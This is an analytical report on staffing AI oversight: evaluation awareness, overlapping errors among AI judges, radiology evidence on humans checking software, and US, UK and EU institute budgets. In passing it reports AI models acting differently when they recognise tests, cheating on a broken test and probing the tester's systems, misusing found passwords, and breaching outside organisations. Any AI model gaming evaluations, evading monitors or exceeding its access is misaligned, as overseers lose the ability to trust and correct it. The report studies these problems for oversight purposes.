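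In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded from the model's internal states that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

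Running more tests doesn't fix this. Suppose a model misuses a stray password in 10 percent of real cases but only 2 percent of tests. A tester who runs the test 500 times will see about 10 misuses, and one who runs it 50,000 times will see about 1,000. Both will report about 2 percent, and the second will be much more confident in the wrong answer. More computing power reduces random error, but removing the bias takes insight into how the model recognises tests. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute.

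### Do AI checkers share blind spots?

Two studies have measured how far AI models' errors overlap, as Catalini and colleagues expect them to, though neither looked at safety audits.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are often right. On a question with four options, two models that picked independently and at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, made substantially more similar errors. More accurate models did too, so better AI checkers may still miss errors made by the models they check.

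Shared training is only one possible cause. Some wrong answers are nearly right, as the study points out, so two good models may both choose them, and a careful person might too.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied a task closer to checking, grading work against a written standard. It compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human graders. When one decision model was confidently wrong, the language models nearly always made the same error, even at their high-effort settings. Using several judges in sequence helped little. A second vendor's decision model, built on a different underlying model, showed much the same pattern.

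Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements among the human graders, and the study's data could not distinguish this from other causes, such as shared training or a reluctance to award top marks. Still, the result weakens the case for simply buying more AI checks. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 errors and an AI checker misses 20 percent of them, leaving 200. If a second checker also misses 20 percent and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 40 remain. If it instead misses 80 percent of the errors that the first one missed, 160 remain for the same cost.

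It is sensible to use checkers from different developers, as Petri 2.0 did with its three judges. In measurements, the mistakes of models from different developers overlap less than those of models from the same developer, but they still overlap. Human checkers help to the extent that their mistakes differ from the machine's, and they may differ less once people have seen the machine's answer.

### Do people check better with AI's help?

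Radiology has the largest studies of people checking a machine. The best-known recent one, from the New York hospital network Northwell Health, appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Software from the company Aidoc analysed 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists who could see the software's results agreed with it in 97.8 percent of cases. Specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist 88.7 percent of the time, according to the trade magazine RT. DOTmed reports that the radiologists were right in 85.6 percent of cases when they rejected a clot that the software had flagged, and in 89.8 percent when they found one that it had missed.

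Despite the low override rate, the radiologists found 483 clots that would otherwise have been missed, which is 15 percent of all confirmed cases and one for every 67 scans. Whether this justifies having a person read every scan depends on how much harm a missed clot does, and it can be fatal. The same reasoning applies to AI oversight, where a reviewer may approve nearly everything and still justify a salary by catching a few errors.

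The radiologists could see the software's answer, so the study compares software alone with radiologists using software, and doesn't show that people are better than machines at finding clots. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reports that in older scans, from 2018 to 2020, the software missed 23 of 717 clots and the radiologists' original reports missed 60. The Northwell percentages should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers reported at a 2024 conference that radiologists were right in 77 percent of disagreements over the same scans, according to Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*.

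Both studies sent only the disagreements to further reviewers. If the software and the radiologist both missed a clot, the scan apparently counted as healthy. This design therefore cannot detect the errors that people and machines share, which matter most for deciding whether one can check the other.

People's reliance on a machine also changes with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large US academic health system that introduced software to flag blood clots. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully; the data don't show which. Meanwhile, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to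 10.4, with no clear change in patients' death rates.

Some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags and others almost none, even after years of use. The researchers tracked how often each radiologist hovered over the software's alerts to look more closely. Those who hovered least and those who hovered most both agreed with the software 81 percent of the time, while those in the middle agreed 91 percent of the time. One radiologist may reject a flag after careful study and another without really looking, but a regulator who judged human oversight by its override rate would treat them as equally good overseers.

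People can also trust a machine too little. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 55,000 women in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and an AI tool read each scan. DOTmed reports that doctors called back 4.6 percent of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2 percent of those flagged by only one radiologist, although the AI was better at identifying cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists tended to agree too often with the AI's wrong flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

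Smaller studies from the same period also differ on whether people rely on AI too much or too little. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions from a simulated AI swayed some of 220 doctors reading chest X-rays. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In January 2024, radiographers overrode an AI tool in 204 of 1,052 X-ray examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray*. The tool made only 101 errors, so at least half of the overrides must have rejected a correct result.

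Whether a person and an AI do better together than alone depends on whether we compare them with the person or with the AI. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that in an early Swedish study of 80,000 women, one radiologist with AI found 20 percent more cancers than two radiologists without it, and the human workload fell by 44 percent. A 2024 meta-analysis, summarised by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, found that AI help cut reading time by 27 percent and raised sensitivity (the share of real cases found) by 12 percent in relative terms. These results show that AI helps doctors, but not that doctors improve on the AI, which is what matters if the AI could work alone.

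Even within radiology, a tool's accuracy on one task is a weak guide to its accuracy on another. The software in the study of older scans found 96.8 percent of clots when doctors already suspected one. Another hospital used a tool to look for clots on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The tool found 65.6 percent of the clots on the scans it analysed, but it failed to analyse about a fifth of the scans, according to *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*. It was still useful, because the hospital's detection rate rose from 0.35 to 0.63 percent of scans.

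Among these studies, only the Anthropic game directly compares a person working with AI against AI alone in overseeing AI, and the pair did clearly better. Evidence from radiology suggests that such an advantage may not last if reviewers get used to a reliable tool or if nobody checks how they use it. It could also shrink if people who rarely audit without help lose the skill.

### Which oversight tasks can AI do?

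Running tests is the task that AI has taken over most fully, but people still have to secure the tests and notice when they are broken. UK AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This attempt set off a security alert.

When an AI reads logs, the main difficulty is knowing what it has missed. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then measured it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower limits. So even a mostly automated reader needs people to produce a reliable set of examples and add to it when models start to cheat in new ways. The institute has also released Transect,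 a tool that it says helps testers follow an agent's work and decide what to look at closely. The testers then check their interpretation against the transcript.

None of the experiments had an AI interview a developer's employees. An auditor who wants to know whether staff feel able to report problems has to win their trust. Staff may speak less freely to a machine whose records their employer could read, or they may speak more freely. A trial to find out would be fairly cheap.

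Signing off on a model means taking responsibility for the conclusion that it is safe enough to release. Sign-off depends on trust and law as well as accuracy. The researcher who led the Swedish screening study of 80,000 women wanted a radiologist to make every final diagnosis, partly out of concern that patients would lose trust if an algorithm missed a cancer. Even if an AI auditor became more accurate than a person, somebody would still have to decide whether its verdict could be binding.

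| Task | What AI can do | Evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Can do | Petri builds the setting, runs the model and scores the results. Another agent's evaluations worked in 88 percent of runs. | Keep tests realistic and secure, and notice faulty ones |
| Reading logs | Can assist | Summaries of single transcripts were almost always right, but the overall report missed two of three saboteurs. | Read the most suspicious transcripts and draw the overall conclusion |
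| Choosing what to test | Can assist | Agents found hidden behaviours in about 37 percent of attempts, and in over 50 percent with the best tools, with up to ten guesses each. | Think of new dangers, write scenarios and decide which leads to follow |
| Interviewing staff | Untested | None of the experiments tried it. | All of it |
| Signing off | Untested | No trial gave an AI final responsibility. In the sabotage game, its unaided report would have missed two of three saboteurs. | Weigh the evidence and answer for the decision |

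## How many staff do government AI institutes need?

AI can run many safety tests and read most of the output, but a government testing institute must also obtain the models, decide which dangers to test for, and explain the results to people in power. Only some of this work grows with the number of models. The best evidence on how many staff it takes comes from the British and American institutes, and from a think tank's estimate of what the American one needs.

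### What the staff do

The work begins with negotiating access to models. In May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure dangerous abilities thoroughly. One agreement can cover a series of models, so the negotiating work grows with the number of developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need no agreement.

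In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the US that could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. But its researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute, however, claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

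Specialists then build the evaluations, for example to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons or contains a backdoor, a hidden way to make it misbehave. Staff can use a finished evaluation on every model, so the amount of this work depends more on the number of dangers than on the number of models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, and concludes that the US centre could hire many engineers early and move them to other work later.

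That is probably too optimistic. Anthropic was already rewriting Petri's older scenarios the year after it released the tool. In spring 2026, the British institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI models could complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Once models can finish a test, it no longer measures the upper limit of their ability, and someone has to build a harder one.

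Testers must also draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so a tester who sets these up badly will underestimate the model. The best setup for one model may not suit the next, so this work grows with each release. The work of testing safeguards grows too. The New York Times watched four British staff use an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it explained how to make anthrax. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

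The work of reading transcripts grows with both the number of models and the number of tests. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by trying every option, or failed because the question was faulty. AI can save more human time on this task than on any other.

Finally, staff brief ministers and officials. In the US, IFP finds that briefings are infrequent and vague because there are too few experts to give them. In the UK, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The amount of briefing needed depends on how many decisions the government faces, and one alarming model can require more briefing than ten ordinary ones.

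Deadlines further increase the number of staff an institute needs. Take a hypothetical institute that tests 12 models a year, each requiring 200 working days of staff time. Over the year it needs 2,400 days of work, or 12 full-time testers who each work 200 days. But if three of the models arrive in the same month and the institute has 20 working days to test them, it needs 600 ÷ 20 = 30 testers. With only 12, it could do 40 percent of the work in time. Real institutes also face time pressure. The British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

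### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and now has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100, but that appears to be the technical staff alone. The institute receives £66 million a year. Besides testing models, it researches ways to make AI safer and distributes more than £15 million in research grants.

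The American centre got a new name in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses it. The change followed an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey the order.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year. IFP puts it at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan, from a government technology fund, that covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so $10 million is the better current figure. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times the US budget without the loan and almost six times the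 budget with it.

The size of the American staff is less certain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people. That would give the US centre fewer than about 83 people if the comparison is with all 250 British staff, or fewer than about 35 if it is with only the hundred or so technical staff. Neither NIST nor ABC News gives a headcount, though ABC News reports that people have left.

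The New York Times lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore but gives no staff numbers for them.

### What would $84 million buy?

IFP estimated what the US centre would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration gave it in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. A limited centre, which could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. One equipped for every task would cost $84 million.

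IFP divides the tasks into four workstreams and assumes that each post costs about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. The headcounts in the last column are rough estimates made by dividing each workstream's cost by $350,000, and are not IFP's own.

| Workstream of the equipped centre | Yearly cost | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
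| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The centre would also need managers, operations staff and other support. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts. Applied to all 149 posts, that ratio adds 15 to 25 people and brings the total to between 163 and 173. IFP then adds 10 percent to staff costs for other overheads, and a further 10 percent of that total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing power.

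These additions bring the cost to between $74 million and $79 million, short of the $84 million total. IFP may allow for more support staff than its ratios suggest. The full $84 million would pay for about 185 people at about $454,000 each ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). An equipped centre would therefore have roughly 160 to 190 staff.

At the same rate, the limited centre would have about 57 staff. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million would pay for 59, the $15 million of fiscal 2026 would pay for 33, and the current $10 million would pay for 22. The 33 figure fits the lower of the two readings of Transformer's comparison, although the actual staff may well cost less than IFP assumes. IFP applies the same salary to every post, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

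The estimate seems reasonable as a budget for the Action Plan, but it is weaker evidence of how many people are needed for safety. IFP spoke to people at evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at places such as the British institute, so the estimate's similarity to the British budget is not independent confirmation. The Action Plan's tasks are also only recommendations, and some of them, such as promoting American standards abroad, have more to do with trade than with safety. About 109 of the 149 posts are for developing and running evaluations, and some of those staff would also write standards or study foreign competitors.

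IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on the centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as the UK spends on its own institute. This is a poor guide to need, because testing a dangerous model takes about as much work in a rich country as in a poor one, and the number of frontier models doesn't depend on the size of the federal budget.

If half of the 39 people in monitoring and testing spent their time reading transcripts, and AI cut that reading by 90 percent, the centre would save about 18 of its 149 posts, or 12 percent. If the number of models doubled and nobody automated anything, those 39 posts would become 78, and the total would rise by 26 percent. If tests went out of date twice as fast as IFP expects, the 70 posts in evaluations and standards could double, which would raise the total by 47 percent. How long tests last may therefore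 affect staffing more than the number of models does. IFP also thinks that work on backdoors and on resistance to attack could usefully employ many more people, because nobody yet knows how to test for either reliably.

Institutes like these will not employ many people. If the institute in each of the nine countries mentioned so far had 185 to 250 staff, the total would be about 1,700 to 2,250, and even three times that number would be a small profession.

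Staff numbers also leave out equipment. The equipped American centre would spend about $5.7 million a year on computing power, based on IFP's percentages. The British institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other researchers.

### Testers without influence

In June 2026, the US government made major decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Its own testing centre had little part in them, according to Transformer.

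Trump's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The head of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, and the order creates no authority for compulsory licensing.

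Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they worked for American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions within three weeks of the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export-control law.

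OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests after what happened to Anthropic.

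CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in government or at the companies had a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. More staff could have produced a more thorough report, but it might still have had no effect.

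Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he eased the ban because "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, criticised the original order for setting no standard and relying on disputed technical facts. The main reason to have a testing institute is to settle such disputes.

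The centre has also lost its leaders. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reports that hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described his appointment as temporary from the outset. The head of NIST became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

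In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the pause and the changes of leadership, and to explain why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers from its website.

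NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models that came out in June and August, a joint assessment with the British institute, and new draft guidance on evaluations. ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. But according to Khanna, the latest reports on Chinese models leave out the models' propaganda and censorship, which the centre was told to study in the Action Plan.

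In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped the move would bring it more prominence and money. If the centre has about 33 staff, the three officials make up almost a tenth of them.

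The order may have created testing jobs at the NSA instead, where staffing is secret. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework. So outsiders can't tell how many government testers the framework needs, or whether it has enough.

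Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to regulate, but it appears to have more influence. Transformer points out that the safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, the British institute can publish, has a senior member advising the prime minister, and works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency.

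### Putting the centre into law

Since no statute sets out the US centre's duties, an administration can change or ignore them without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At IFP's rates, $20 million would pay for about 44 people, but authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

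Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, considered the sum too small and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, enough for about 220 people. He then withdrew it, along with another amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Another reason, according to Transformer, was that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

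The best argument for the bill is that a future administration could not easily abolish a centre that exists in law, and skilled people may be more willing to join one that will last. But the bill would not have changed much in June 2026. Legal status alone would not have obliged the White House to consult the testers or given them the right to publish, and a president could still have removed the director. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

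Other proposals would give the centre's findings more weight. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST, authorise $100 million and have it license private auditors. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government should have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it orders a company to suspend public access to a model. Officials would then have a reason to want good technical evidence, which the centre's staff could supply.

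The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the existing voluntary tests are enough. It fears that a government with the power to block models would eventually use it to demand changes to the political views that models express. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with the centre if that information can lead to enforcement against them. If the centre gained stronger powers, it could therefore lose some of its access, unless Congress also made access compulsory.

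## Can regulators staff the enforcement of AI laws?

The European AI Office has been able to force developers to cooperate since August 2026, a power the British and American testing institutes lack. Its powers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. The two units that enforce the rules for these models had 71 staff in total that summer. That is probably enough to question every developer and pursue a few serious cases, but not to test every developer's models. National authorities, which will supervise most other AI systems, have made even less progress.

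### One enforcement action, step by step

In the warehouse case, an agent logged in with a password it had found in an old email. Suppose other companies have similar trouble with agents built on the same model. The AI Office has opened reporting channels for the public, whistleblowers and firms that build on other developers' models, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A case handler has to sort the reports and decide whether they point to a fault in the model or to careless customers.

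The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. If these fail, it can send a formal request for information. The request can cover the documents that developers must keep and anything else the Office needs to assess compliance, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. In this case, the Office might ask for a log of every login with a stray password, and for proof that the developer's staff reviewed each one. A lawyer has to connect each question to a legal duty, and an engineer has to know which logs should exist, because otherwise the developer can answer truthfully and reveal very little. A developer can be fined for a misleading answer alone, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI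 Act* (2026).

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission must specify what kind of access it wants and by when, so engineers have to design the test before lawyers can draft the decision. Access can extend to the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, presumably so that the developer can't see what the testers are looking for. This step requires people who build evaluations, AI researchers who can draw out a model's full ability, and security specialists, since a leak of the weights would severely harm the developer.

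Before the Commission hands testing to outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months and whether they can keep the material secure. Existing evaluation organisations often work with developers by agreement, so the first criterion could rule out some of the best candidates or at least make them harder to use.

Suppose the evaluation shows that the model misuses stray passwords in 8 percent of runs. The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. A developer will usually offer a fix first. Engineers have to repeat the tests to see whether the fix works, and economists have to estimate what a withdrawal would cost the businesses that depend on the model. In urgent cases the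 Commission can act on an apparent breach and keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if it has technical staff who can drop other work at once.

Fining a developer involves the most paperwork. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly all the documents on the Commission's file, but the developer sees versions without other companies' business secrets. If the file holds 20,000 documents and each takes five minutes to check for secrets, checking them would take 1,667 hours, or about a year's work for one person. AI could do most of the first pass. Accountants must establish the developer's turnover, and litigators must defend the decision, because the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce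 or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

The working days in this table are invented, because the Commission has not yet taken a case through all four steps.

| Step | Main specialists | Assumed working days |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Lawyers, engineers who know what records to expect | 60 |
| Model evaluation | Evaluation engineers, AI researchers, security specialists | 400 |
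| Corrective order | Engineers, economists, lawyers | 140 |
| Fine | Lawyers, document handlers, accountants | 600 |
| Total | | 1,200 |

At 200 working days a year, one complete action takes six people a full year. Information requests to 30 developers, at 60 person-days each, would take nine full-time staff (30 × 60 ÷ 200), which the Office can manage. Evaluating one model from each developer, at 400 person-days per model, would take 60 staff (30 × 400 ÷ 200), more than its whole safety unit. If AI halved the work of evaluation, 30 people could do it, but the unit would have few left for anything else.

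The AI Office's first months fit this pattern. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright.

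OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more detail, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for staff who can verify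 developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. To hear of such events before the public does, an office needs people who follow developers closely between cases, which more lawyers would not have provided. A large part of the 71 may already be busy with requests.

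### How many people does the AI Office have?

The Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff when it set up the office in May 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, the German MEP Voss (2024) complained that by December the office had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The rest worked on areas such as international coordination and AI for social good.

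The European Commission's AI Office passed 140 staff in mid-2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit and that most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Departures or different ways of counting the unit's members could explain the difference.

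The Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance have 71 staff between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This is the best measure of enforcement staff, although the compliance unit also has other duties. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people.

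*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts. If so, enforcement staff started work without the extra colleagues announced in the headline. In November 2025, the Office was already planning to hire 53 people (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Slow recruitment is part of the problem, and at least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025 (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*).

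The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. They can alert the Office to a systemic risk and carry out evaluations, but they have other jobs. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would add 1,200 days, equal to six full-time staff. The panel is probably most useful for rare knowledge, such as how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, which the Office may need for only a few weeks a year.

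One of the two estimates that have shaped the debate over the Office's staffing came from Voss, who wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He based this number on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and argued that AI deserved the same ambition. He also pointed out that the UK's institute already had over 150 staff and no law to enforce. Neither comparison measures the work that the AI Act creates. The Digital Services Act team supervised about 25 very large platforms and search engines at the time, so 200 staff would have meant eight for each. The same ratio for 30 model developers would require 240 staff.

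Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks later asked the Commission to increase staff from 36 to 160, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither account includes a workload calculation, so the number is best treated as expert judgement. It covers a narrower job than Voss's 200, so it should be compared with the roughly 36 to 40 people in the safety unit rather than the 140 in the whole Office. Pour Demain's figure is about four times the unit's present staff.

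Using the invented working-day figures above, sending a request to each of 30 developers and evaluating one model from each every year would take 69 people, 9 for the requests and 60 for the evaluations. An office of 160 would have 91 left for orders, fines and everything else. So 160 is a reasonable size for an office that tests every developer routinely, and more than it needs if it tests only after something has gone wrong. If a thorough evaluation took twice as long, the evaluations would take 120 people and the requests still 9, leaving 31 for orders, fines and everything else.

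The AI Office's work is also growing. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment to the Act also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells freight companies an agent built on its own model, for example, the Office supervises both the model and the agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on the separate enforcement procedure that the Commission is drafting for these systems. Some of the planned 40 posts may therefore go to work that neither Voss nor Pour Demain counted.

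Time is another constraint. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, and each investigative step restarts that five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. A small staff could therefore win a case long after the developer has retired the model. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the platform X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, a period in which frontier developers release several models.

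### National authorities and the postponed rules

The AI Act leaves enforcement for most AI systems to authorities in the 27 member states. Each country had to name a single point of contact for market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, by August 2025. Only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. Naming a contact is easier than staffing an authority, and it doesn't show how many staff a country has. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it said that success would also depend on member states giving their authorities adequate resources, which suggests that some had not done so.

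Poland shows how a designated authority can end up without its own staff. Its government had planned a separate bureau to support the new AI regulator, KRiBSI. After budget objections, the February 2026 draft of the law put the daily enforcement staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. KRiBSI's members include representatives of the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators, so it has knowledge of those industries. The argument for one central body is that specialists are too scarce and expensive to spread over many offices. But a regulator whose staff work for a ministry may find it hard to investigate that ministry's own AI systems.

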